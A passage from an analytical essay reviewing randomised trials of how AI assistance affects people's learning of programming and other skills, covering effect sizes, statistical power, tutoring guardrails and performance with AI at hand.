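The 1.96 is how many standard errors a result must be from zero to count as significant, and the 0.84 adds enough margin for a real effect to reach significance four times in five. Shen and Tamkin planned for *d* = 0.85, half the effect in their pilot, which takes about 22 people per group. For the effect they found, they would have needed 29 per group, slightly more than the 26 they had. To detect *d* = 0.3, which could still matter to someone planning months of study, they would have needed 178 per group. With 26, they had about a one in five chance of detecting it.

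Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. With 26 people per group, a difference is significant only if the measured *d* is at least about 0.56. If the true effect were 0.3, any significant result would be at least about 1.9 times too large. A rough 95% confidence interval around the measured 0.738 runs from about 0.2 to 1.3, or from 4 to 27 percentage points on the quiz. The trial is decent evidence that AI users learned less, but it gives only an imprecise estimate of the difference.

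It is even weaker on speed. The difference in times corresponds to a *d* of about 0.24, and a trial would need roughly 280 people per group to detect that reliably.

### Errors that taught the control group

The gap between the groups was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin suspect this is because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The median participant in the control group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group.

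Some of these errors involved ideas covered in the quiz. In Trio, calling an asynchronous function doesn't run it; the programmer has to put *await* in front of the call. If she forgets it on a line that should pause the program for a second, the program doesn't pause, and Python prints a warning that the call "was never awaited". To fix the problem, she has to learn how calling such a function differs from running it. The assistant could write code that worked the first time, so its users had less reason to learn this difference.

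If this explanation is right, AI deprives learners of practice in the skill they most need for checking its work. But the researchers hadn't planned to compare question types, and they didn't vary the number of errors independently of the AI. To test the explanation, they could give some AI users code with planted mistakes and see whether those users did better on the quiz.

### Six ways of using the assistant

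Shen and Tamkin also watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative debugging | Had AI repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
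| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Generation, then comprehension | Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The two people who let AI write everything and then asked about it scored more than twice as high as the four delegators, who worked almost exactly the same way but without the follow-up questions. This doesn't establish that asking questions afterwards makes up for letting AI write the code, because participants chose how to use the assistant and may have chosen according to what they already knew. Someone with years of asyncio experience could ask one good question about Trio, write the code and do well on the quiz, and she might have done equally well with no assistant. Similarly, people who repeatedly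 asked AI to fix their code may have done so because they were already lost, in which case their confusion explains both the 31 minutes and the 24%.

The groups are also very small. Individual quiz scores had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, so the average score of two people has a standard error of about 15 points, and that of seven people about 8. Six patterns make fifteen possible pairs, and the largest difference among them will usually look impressive even by chance. Anthropic says this part of the analysis doesn't establish a causal link. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes a similar point about several trials in this field, which randomly assigned the interface or the kind of feedback but not how people thought while using it.

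A trial could settle this by randomly assigning people either to ask AI only for explanations or to have it write the code. It would need about 64 people in each group to detect an effect of *d* = 0.5. Until someone runs that trial, the conceptual inquiry row is probably the most useful, since it has the most people and resembles Nanda's rule that learners should use AI only as a tutor while working through tutorials. Those seven people scored about as well as the control group. That fits his view that careful use does no harm, but it doesn't indicate that they learned more than they would have without AI.

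### Goedecke's objections

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke accepts that people learn much less when they simply hand a problem to a model, but he disputes the idea that AI didn't make them faster. He says that half of the AI users spent most of their time retyping code they could have pasted, and that the others were 25% faster than the control group.

The count is roughly right. Nine AI users retyped the assistant's code, nine pasted it, four did both and four mostly wrote their own, so the share who pasted is half if it includes those who did both and about a third if it doesn't. The 25% speed advantage is harder to confirm. Delegators, the fastest of the six groups of AI users, took 19.5 minutes. The control group took 23 minutes according to Shen and Tamkin's discussion and about 25 according to Anthropic's chart, which makes the delegators 15%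 to 22% faster.

Leaving out the retypers also undoes the random assignment. They may be careful people who would work slowly with any tool, and people like them are still in the control group. Shen and Tamkin mainly attribute the lack of a speed-up to the time some participants spent writing questions, up to 11 minutes in total. Goedecke is right about current practice, though, because nobody retypes code that an agent has already put in the file. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how fast people work now. Retyping didn't improve learning either, since those who retyped scored about the same as those who pasted.

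He also argues that someone who learns less from each task may still learn more overall if she finishes more tasks. In his example, a person who learns 75% as much per task breaks even if each task takes 75% of the time. On average, the AI group in the trial did not break even. If quiz scores are a proxy for learning, the group learned 77% as much per task (50/65) and could do 1.09 times as many tasks in the same time (25/23), so it learned 84% as much per hour. For delegators, the hourly figure is 77%. A coding agent might change this calculation greatly. If a task took a fifth of the time, the learner would need to retain only a fifth as much from each to break even. But she would have to retain something new each time, and five tasks that she barely reads may all leave her with the same vague idea of how the library works.

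Goedecke's complaint about the model's age matters less for the quiz. GPT-4o was already old when the paper came out, but it could solve both tasks completely. A better model might have explained Trio more clearly, but it would also have made even fewer mistakes for people to learn from. His remark that engineers are paid to deliver software rather than to learn is fair, but it doesn't apply to a newcomer who has set aside a month for learning.

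### Students tested again after two days

Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz right after the tasks, so they couldn't tell whether the gap would last. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested computer science students twice. The students were in or just past their first programming course, much closer to beginners than the Trio group. They had 30 minutes to complete three short C functions. The analysis covers 29 students who used ChatGPT and 26 who used Google with its AI features switched off. Afterwards, without seeing their code, the students answered ten open questions about the tasks, their own solutions and related concepts, and they answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

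| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the coding tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Time spent on the tasks | 16.4 min | 24.1 min |

The differences in recall were significant both times, with effect sizes of 0.71 and 0.77, close to Shen and Tamkin's. Neither group forgot significantly faster than the other, so the AI users' disadvantage came from learning less initially. Immediately afterwards, 85% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of code they had submitted, compared with 48% of those with ChatGPT.

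People remember code better if they wrote it, but a student can forget every line and still write the function again. Bergh and Vassar didn't ask anyone to do that, so their test measured memory of the work more than programming skill. The AI group also spent a third less time on the tasks. Per minute of work, they recalled slightly more than the others, although this comparison is rough because some questions covered general knowledge that students may already have had. Bergh and Vassar say their data can't separate the effect of spending less time from the effect of thinking less.

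In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Students with and without AI spent the same time on average. Those with AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later. The gains faded among students who had AI write the essay for them, but they chose to use it that way, so other differences between students may explain this. The results suggest that AI can help people learn facts and concepts if they put the time it saves back into studying. The trial did not involve programming, and it is weaker evidence about debugging, which people seem to learn by doing.

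Other results from programming courses are mixed. Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier trial in which AI improved novices' Python work but made no significant difference to what they retained, either immediately or a week later. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies with 1,069 learners and found an average effect on exam scores of 0.14 in AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47. Three of the ten studies let AI users keep the AI during the exam, which significantly affected the results, so the average mixes learning with assisted performance. The true effects also varied widely between studies, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. A loss as large as Shen and Tamkin's is near the bad end of that range but consistent with it.

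### When an agent edits the code

The assistants in the programming trials above answered questions in a chat window, whereas *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that changed the user's files directly. In the trial, 54 computer science students had up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a larger board. One group had the agent. The other had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of at most five lines, so students in that group had to write or adapt all the code themselves. The trial compares two kinds of AI help and has no group without AI.

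The agent group built better games faster, but they did much worse on twelve questions about their own code (*d* above 0.80). Then everyone got the restricted chatbot and 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button. The agent group did only slightly better at this, even though they started from better code. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of that code, the agent group did worse. This result is only suggestive, because the agent had improved the starting code.

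The students' prior knowledge bears on the dispute about background. With the restricted chatbot, students who had done better on an initial test of web programming built better games. With the agent, prior knowledge made no clear difference to the game, but it still strongly predicted how well students understood their code. An employer who saw only the games built with the agent would have trouble telling which students had known more beforehand.

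The agent group's poorer understanding may not mean that they were less able to check code. Agent users did worse on three of the four types of question, which were about recognising parts of their code and saying what a piece of it was for. The trial found no clear disadvantage on the fourth type, which was about how the website would behave if someone changed a given piece of code. That kind of reasoning is probably the closest to looking for a bug.

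Reviewing the agent's code didn't fully make up for not writing it. Students who accepted changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, against 62% for those who accepted changes automatically. The students who reviewed each file had also known more to begin with, but they still scored below the chatbot group's average. Of the agent users' prompts, 79% simply copied the task's requirements. The researchers hadn't told the students that questions about the code would follow, so they had little reason to study it. A newcomer who expects to defend her experiment to a mentor has more reason to study the code.

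### Whether people give up sooner

Much of research consists of sticking with a problem after several attempts have failed, so a tool that made people quit earlier could do harm even if they learned just as much from it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect in three trials with 1,222 people recruited online, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Participants worked through a series of problems, and some had an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Pay didn't depend on the answers, and anyone could skip a problem.

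| | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In all three trials, people who had used AI solved significantly fewer of the last three problems. The first trial exaggerates the difference because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems. Participants with AI could pass this filter by copying the AI's answers, so more of the weak participants stayed in the AI group. The second trial, the largest, excluded people based on a test taken without AI, and the effect on solving fell from *d* = 0.45 to 0.20.

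The evidence on giving up is weaker. In the second trial, the difference in skipping wasn't significant (*p* = 0.239). The effect size was 0.10, and by the formula above, a trial would need about 1,600 people per group to detect an effect that small reliably. The control group had also just spent the whole session solving problems unaided, so its lead may be due to recent practice rather than harm from AI.

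In the second trial, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, against 76% for those who had asked for hints. This looks like the patterns Shen and Tamkin found, and it has the same weakness, which is that people chose for themselves how to use the AI. People who had the assistant but said they never used it solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%. The two groups had almost the same experience, so most of that gap must come from differences between the people in them. Liu and colleagues also cite a school trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which an AI tutor set up to guide pupils did less harm than an ordinary chatbot. That trial avoids the weakness because the researchers decided which pupils got which tool.

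Adults have already learned fractions, and a session lasted only about 15 minutes. The trials give a newcomer some reason to practise without AI before she has to work without it, but they are very weak evidence about whether months of using agents would make her give up on a difficult bug.

### From an hour to several months

Shen and Tamkin think their trial understates the problem for people who use coding agents, because users have even less to do with an agent than with a chat assistant. Balepur and colleagues' results are consistent with this, except on the questions about changes. In other ways, a newcomer who studies for months has advantages over the participants in these trials. Participants had been told to hurry or had no reason to learn, and one of Shen and Tamkin's AI users wrote afterwards, "I feel like I got lazy." A motivated learner can reread code the next day, redo a task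 by hand, or go back to her own experiment when she notices she can't explain it, and none of the programming trials gave participants the chance to do this.

In each trial, both groups worked on short tasks without a teacher. The results are therefore evidence about whether and how a self-directed learner should use AI, but not about how she would compare with someone who has a degree.

Even if the losses are real, they may be small compared with the difference between weeks and years. Suppose a learner takes in 77% as much per task as she would without AI, as the Trio scores suggest. She could make up for it by doing 1.3 times as many tasks, which would turn a four-week plan into one of about five weeks. The real loss could be larger, because Shen and Tamkin didn't measure what people would have scored without doing the tasks. If that score were 30%, the AI group gained 20 points and the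 control group 35, and the four-week plan would take seven weeks, a substantial increase but still far less than years.

This calculation assumes that more of the same practice closes the gap. It would be wrong if learners who always delegate never encounter certain kinds of error, because they could then work for a year and still not recognise them. The quiz results on debugging make that a reasonable worry, but an hour is too short to show whether the gap closes with time. To find out, researchers would have to follow learners for several months and regularly ask them to find unfamiliar planted errors, both unaided and with their usual tools.

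## Trials of AI set up to teach

If learners lose something when AI does the work for them, an AI that gives hints instead of solutions might prevent the loss. Bastani and colleagues tested this with about a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some practised with ordinary GPT-4, some with a version that had guardrails, and some without AI. The guardrails were instructions telling the model to give hints designed by teachers and withhold the answer. Afterwards everyone took an exam without AI.

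### Hints instead of answers

Students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on the exam, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. With the guardrails, practice scores were 127% higher than the control group's and exam scores were about the same. The guardrails therefore seem to have removed the loss on the exam, but they didn't produce a gain.

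Contractor and Reyes convert the 17% to 0.19 standard deviations, or about 5 percentage points on the exam, which is much smaller than the effect in Shen and Tamkin's trial. The result is also less certain than one would expect from the number of students. Bastani and colleagues assigned students to conditions in groups, and students in the same group tend to do similarly well because they share things like a teacher. This gives less information than assigning the same number of students individually, and the usual statistical correction can understate the uncertainty when there are few groups. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, reanalysed the data and found that the evidence for a loss depends on how one makes this correction.

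The guardrails also changed two things at once, withholding solutions and supplying hints from teachers. A newcomer to safety research can easily tell a model to withhold solutions, but she can't write the hints herself because she doesn't yet know where people usually go wrong. A current model may be able to identify common mistakes in well-documented subjects, but the trial doesn't show how well hints work when no teacher has prepared them.

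### How widely the results vary

Contractor and Reyes ran their own trial of students writing essays and compared 14 others in which some students learned with AI and everyone then took a test without it. On average, AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). The table gives six of the trials, with each result measured against a group that had no AI.

| Subject and place | People | What the AI group had | Unaided result (*d*) |
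|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Turkey | 839 | Ordinary GPT-4 | −0.19 |
| | | GPT-4 with guardrails | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, Sierra Leone | 1,423 | Gemini in lessons led by a teacher | 0.26 |
| Esperanto, Nottingham | 572 | ChatGPT | 0.04 |
| | | ChatGPT and written advice on learning with it | −0.12 |
| Java programming, Munich | 275 | ChatGPT | −0.01 |
| | | A tutor that guides students step by step | −0.07 |
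| Dental surgery skills, Wuhan | 187 | ChatGPT and training videos | 0.67 |
| Construction engineering | 95 | An AI assistant | 0.09 |
| | | The same assistant with a set sequence of prompts | 0.86 |

The largest of these trials, reported in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), took place in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Researchers randomly chose half of the mathematics classrooms in each school and grade to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini, in half of their lessons for eight weeks. The other classrooms had ordinary lessons. In the Gemini lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, students worked on it with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. About three quarters of Gemini's messages asked a guiding question, and only 2% gave a direct solution. Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation wrote the tests and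 scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

The gain of 0.26 standard deviations has a wide confidence interval, from 0.03 to 0.49. Because the trial assigned only 48 classrooms, its estimate is about as precise as one from a trial that assigned 290 students individually. Google and Fab AI equate the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning. That figure is large because students in poorer countries typically progress slowly, by about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year on these numbers. It is therefore little evidence that AI could help an adult learn in weeks what a good degree teaches in years.

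Students who were already better at mathematics gained more. The benefit rose by 0.195 for each additional standard deviation in a student's starting score, so a student one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, and a student one standard deviation below average only about 0.06. If the same holds for technical adults, AI teaching would help a physicist moving into interpretability more than someone who knows little mathematics.

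In the Nottingham experiment, by Franco and colleagues, university students had a 15-minute Esperanto lesson and about 20 minutes of practice questions. One group could only browse the web, another had ChatGPT, and a third had ChatGPT with brief written advice on using it to learn. On a paid 15-question exam without AI, the three groups scored about the same. Students given the advice pasted fewer questions into ChatGPT than those who had ChatGPT alone, but scored no higher. Students with AI also attempted fewer practice questions, which may have offset any benefit from better explanations. With about 190 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.29 standard deviations or more, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit.

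Huang and colleagues' dental trial had a much better result with a much weaker model. For a week, 187 students learned operative skills from videos, and half of them also had ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. Those with ChatGPT did considerably better on a virtual-reality test. One possible reason is that ChatGPT could explain a procedure but couldn't carry it out, so students still had to practise it themselves, whereas a coding agent can do the task a newcomer is trying to learn. The ChatGPT group also had an extra resource, and a good textbook or a helpful classmate might have produced some of the same gain.

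### Teaching programming students to ask for help

Programming results are less encouraging. In Munich, Bassner and colleagues gave students in an introductory course a 90-minute Java exercise. Students with ChatGPT or the step-by-step tutor did better on the exercise than those without AI, but not on a supervised test of what they had learned. The tutor had no advantage over ChatGPT. The analysis left out 177 of the 452 students assigned, which could have hidden a difference or created one. Contractor and Reyes also include two Python experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, with effects of 0.25 and 0.42 in AI's favour, but neither was statistically significant on its own. AI teaching may help programming students, but these trials can't establish that it does.

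Learners may not need a special tutor if they can learn to get better help from an ordinary chatbot. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of teaching this in a first-year programming course in Canada. The shortest was a two-sentence reminder to use AI as a tutor, not a shortcut. In the longest, which took a typical student 37 minutes, students wrote prompts and an automated system corrected them. A good prompt told the AI to act as a tutor, described the student's level and difficulties, and specified what the AI mustn't give away.

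Six weeks later, the students had to write such a prompt on paper for a database problem, a topic outside the course. Compared with before the lesson, scores rose by 6 percentage points among those who had only read the reminder and by 24 points among those who had practised longest. On the final programming exam, these two groups averaged 67.2% and 71.0% respectively, and the differences among the four groups were not significant.

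Better prompting may still affect programming skill, because the trial was too small to rule it out. A gap of 3.8 points is a *d* of about 0.23, and by the formula used earlier, detecting it reliably would take about 300 people per group. Xiao and colleagues had between 102 and 112, because fewer than half of the 1,024 students they assigned completed every stage. The prompting score measured how closely students followed the recipe they had been taught, and the only evidence that they used it in their own studies is what they reported. Every group received instruction, so the trial can't show whether the reminder itself helped on the exam.

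*AI Cosmos* (2026), by a team at Tsinghua University, tested a system in which several AI agents take roles such as explainer and mentor and share a coding workspace with the learner. When she runs her program, the result is added to the conversation, so the agents can use it in their next explanation. In a randomised trial, learners using the system mastered more unseen programming problems than learners taught by an ordinary language model. Both groups used the same underlying model, so a more capable model can't explain the difference.

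Unseen problems are a better test of programming than questions about code the learner has just written. But the system's builders tested it themselves, and they compared it with another AI teacher. The result is some evidence that practice in a shared workspace works better than a conversation, but it doesn't show how either compares with a programming course.

### Why withholding help can work

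When an AI withholds a solution, the learner has to recall what she knows, check her own work and correct her errors. Psychologists call such obstacles desirable difficulties, because they make practice harder but often make learning last longer. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* argues that an assistant that does these steps for the learner also removes the practice, much as Shen and Tamkin suspected.

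An AI tutor can also fail by withholding too much help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues that compared kinds of AI feedback among 329 students. Students who were told what to change had nearly three times the odds of revising their work as students who only got questions to reflect on. Combining the two worked best. The trial measured revisions, not later skill, but it suggests that beginners often can't act on a question like "What could be wrong here?" For example, a newcomer who gets a strange result from an interpretability experiment may need to be told that the fault is in her prompt formatting before she can find it.

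Putting an idea into one's own words may help for a similar reason. Kreijkes and colleagues required secondary-school students to take notes while they used AI, which raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations compared with using AI alone. Practice with feedback leaves more of the work to the learner, who does the whole task while the AI only assesses it. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues with 968 people, participants practised responding to others with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. Nanda's exercise in which the learner explains a technique and the model corrects her also provides practice with feedback, though a model can probably judge whether a reply is kind more easily than whether a subtle claim about a neural network is correct.

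Contractor and Reyes use a mathematical model to show how AI can help one learner and harm another. In the model, a student reads about a topic and writes an essay on it. Her knowledge at the end is

*K* = (*a* + *t*)*r* + *bw*,

where *r* is her effort on reading and *w* her effort on writing. The numbers *a* and *b* are how much she learns from each unit of reading and writing, and *t* is what AI adds to each unit of reading by explaining things. If she has AI write the essay, her own work no longer improves it, so she puts less effort into both activities.

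In their illustration, Contractor and Reyes set every other quantity in the model to 1. With those values, handing the essay to AI cuts the student's reading effort by half and her writing effort by two thirds. She then learns as much as a student without AI only if *t* is at least 1, which means AI has to double what she learns from each unit of reading. If she writes the essay herself, she benefits from any *t* above zero.

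The real values could be quite different, and the evidence from their own trial is thin. Students who had AI write their essays handed in much better work than the control group, but the advantage was gone a week later when they wrote without AI. Only about six students used AI purely in this way. The model also fits a newcomer who builds a project to show employers. She gains less from handing the work to AI the more she cares about the skill itself.

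### The tool and what learners do with it

The Turkish trial is good evidence that the choice of interface affected exam scores, subject to the doubts about its precision. It is weaker evidence that students with the guardrails did better because they thought harder, since a student who gets only hints can keep asking for more until the answer is obvious, and one who gets a full solution can test it line by line.

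Researchers might try to estimate the effect of thinking harder from the effect of the interface. In Turkey, guardrails raised the average exam score by 0.18 standard deviations compared with ordinary GPT-4. Suppose they did so while getting an extra 30% of students to work problems out for themselves. Dividing 0.18 by 0.3 gives a gain of 0.6 standard deviations for each student who changed her behaviour. But this is correct only if the guardrails affected learning in no other way. If some students learned from a teacher's well-chosen hint, their gain would be wrongly attributed to effort. The Esperanto trial is a reason for caution, because the written advice changed how students used ChatGPT but their scores didn't improve.

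Records of how people use AI can't answer the question either. Companies have data on millions of conversations, but most come from skilled people using abilities they already have (the "stock"), and the data don't include later tests without AI. Trials do include such tests, but mostly cover small numbers of people who are still acquiring the ability (its "formation"). *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* calls this mismatch the stock–formation gap and notes that the same person can be on both sides, for example when an experienced engineer learns an unfamiliar library. If she used an agent for interpretability work, usage data could show that she got a lot done, but not whether she was learning interpretability or having the agent do it for her.

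### Adults studying without a teacher

Most of the successful designs kept a teacher involved. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK schools, a human tutor supervised the AI's side of each conversation. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) bases its result on 4,768 students whose instructors had written plans for how each course would use AI. Its analysis of learning excluded ten classes because students could have used AI on the tests.

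A teacher may account for much of the benefit. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated analysis of studies in mathematics, estimates an effect of 0.68 when AI supplements ordinary teaching, 0.21 when students use it as a standalone tool, and 0.09 when it replaces the teacher. These figures are on nearly the same scale as *d*. The studies differed in other ways too, so having a teacher doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.68 and 0.21. But someone learning research engineering alone should probably expect an effect closer to 0.21. She might do better with a mentor who sets the problems and leaves the routine explanations to AI.

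The closest match to adult self-study is *The GPT Surprise* (2024), a trial with 5,831 learners in an online coding class. Offering them a chatbot reduced their engagement with the course, although those who used it did better on the exam. Only 539 of the 3,581 people emailed about the chatbot clicked through to it, so the exam result comes from a small and probably unusual minority. The drop in engagement is more worrying for people who study alone, since they have no deadlines or classmates to bring them back.

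An adult can still copy parts of the designs that worked, such as attempting a problem before asking for a hint and testing herself regularly without AI. These rules are easy to break because she can ask for the full answer at any time. None of these trials measured how long people stick to such rules on their own.

The trials also compare AI with an ordinary lesson, a web search, another AI tool or nothing, but not with a supervised engineering job. An AI tutor could teach loops better than a lecture does and still be a poor replacement for a colleague who reviews the learner's code for months.

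Even the good results are far too small to turn years of the same study into weeks. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, one study session without AI raised scores by 1.02 standard deviations, and access to AI added about 27% to that gain in the same time. If that rate held throughout a four-year degree, which is a generous assumption, the degree would still take more than three years. Nanda's curriculum takes only weeks because it leaves out most of the material. These trials can't show how well that works, because the groups in each comparison studied the same material.

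## Trials of what people can do while AI is at hand

A low score on an unaided test matters less if people will always have AI when they work. A newcomer could fairly argue that an employer should judge her by what she produces with her usual tools, just as it lets an accountant use a spreadsheet. That argument depends on how good her assisted work is. Several trials have measured the quality of such work by giving people tasks outside their own field and letting them use AI throughout.

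### Consultants doing data science

In spring 2024, for the paper *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues randomly assigned 986 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to two groups. More than 60% of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics. One group got ChatGPT with GPT-4 and up to 20 minutes of training in using it for technical problems. The other got similar training in using Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Each consultant then tried two data science tasks, drawn at random from three, with about 90 minutes for each. For comparison, 44 of the firm's data scientists did the tasks without AI.

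In the coding task, consultants wrote Python to clean and combine two messy data files and pick out five customers. In the statistics task, they looked for faults in an AI-style plan for predicting who would take out a mortgage, read plots and worked out probabilities. In the prediction task, they built their own model of football results and judged how predictable each match was. The researchers designed all three tasks so that GPT-4 would be useful as a guide but get the answer wrong on its own.

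The table shows how far each group fell short of the data scientists' average, in percentage points. For the prediction task, it shows the distance from the closest data scientist's answer.

| Task | Without AI | With AI | With AI, people who could already code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 5 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 5 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 20 |

The remaining gap between consultants with AI and data scientists on the coding task was not statistically significant. People with the least coding experience gained the most on both coding and statistics. Only about half of the 986 participants finished both tasks, but the main results held when the researchers accounted for dropouts. This is good evidence that AI can bring an outsider close to a specialist on a short technical task. The statistics result is particularly encouraging because part of that task was checking a plan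 of the kind an AI might write.

The coding scores overstate the quality of the finished work. They give credit for each of ten steps, but a consultant needed all ten to identify the right customers. Nobody without AI managed this in the time allowed. With AI, five people did, out of about 167 who handed in the task. The researchers defined a correct answer strictly, so some of the others may have come very close, but nearly everyone would have given the client a wrong list of the five customers.

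The data scientists also worked without AI, whereas a safety team choosing between a newcomer and a specialist would let both use it. Among the consultants with AI, those who could already code came closer to the benchmark than the average on every task, which gives some idea of what background adds when everyone has the same tool.

The prediction task is the most like research because the consultants had to choose their own method. Among those without AI, people who could code did about as well as people who had never tried, so a lack of programming skill probably wasn't what held them back. AI helped on this task too, but it left the largest gap of any task, even for competent coders. Someone who relies on AI for an interpretability project may likewise get the code working quickly while their choice of measurement remains doubtful.

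Afterwards, everyone answered five questions without ChatGPT, on topics such as filtering rows in Python and handling missing data. The two groups did equally well. The ChatGPT users had done much better on the tasks, but they learned no more from them than people who had struggled through with a search engine. Wiles and colleagues aptly compare AI to an exoskeleton, which gives its wearer extra strength only while it is worn. The result doesn't show that the ChatGPT users learned nothing. There was also no detectable sign that they learned less than the other group, as the programmers who used AI did in Shen and Tamkin's trial, though five general questions could easily miss a difference.

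Using ChatGPT also made the consultants worse at judging it. When asked about four problems that GPT-4 could not solve, such as finding the best move in a game of tic-tac-toe, they rated its chances of solving them 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group did. The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, warns in its summary that employees may not know enough to check their work. Wiles and colleagues suggest adding someone with a deep understanding of data science to the team to oversee it. This could work well in a safety team, but it would still depend on one member having the training that another lacks.

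GPT-4 could only advise, so the consultants had to run the code themselves. A current coding agent could probably do the whole coding task and correct many of its own mistakes, which would let far more people get the right five names. It is harder to say how much a newer model would help with the prediction task, where the consultant still has to decide whether the method suits the question.

### Plausible answers and distant fields

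AI assistance can also make work worse. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) describes a 2023 trial of GPT-4 with 758 consultants from the same firm, doing work in their own profession. On creative and analytical jobs, such as market segmentation, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of over 40% higher quality. On a business case that required combining interviews with figures from a spreadsheet, those with GPT-4 were 13% less likely than the control group to reach the right answer, and those who had also received an overview of prompting were 24% less likely.

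These were trained people doing familiar work, and many still accepted a wrong answer that sounded right. A newcomer has less knowledge to check such an answer against. The model is old, and a current one might well solve that case. But people now give models harder cases, and they still need a way to tell which ones are too hard for the model.

AI may also help newcomers less when their background is further from the field they are entering. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested this at a large UK firm, along with whether AI lets people from one occupation do another's work at all. Participants outlined an article and then wrote it. In Fortune (2026), the researchers say that AI effectively eliminated the gap between specialists and others in outlining. They also describe a "wall", a threshold beyond which AI no longer closes that gap. Writing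 articles is very different from research engineering, so this is weak evidence about safety work. It does suggest that results for a physicist who moves into interpretability may not hold for a policy analyst who makes the same move.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A research project also takes much longer than a consultant's 90 minutes. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, followed 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, which is nearly as long as Nanda's full-time month. They worked on five laboratory tasks that model a workflow of concern to biosecurity specialists. They had goals but no instructions or training in the techniques. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models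 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the actual rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

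Because completion rates were low, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, but AI may have done some harm or more than doubled the success rate. Because this analysis was unplanned, it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

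Participants with AI tended to get further before they stopped. A larger share of the AI group succeeded at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. On one task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI (*p* = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong technical details. The AI group started requesting materials earlier but requested the correct ones at about the same rate as the other group. People who used AI more heavily did no better on the one task where the researchers could make that comparison. Both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource.

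Biology novices gained much more from AI on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds, and accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. The biggest gain came on a coding task, where the average score was 0.78 with AI and 0.17 without. The two groups scored about the same on only one test, which was long-form.

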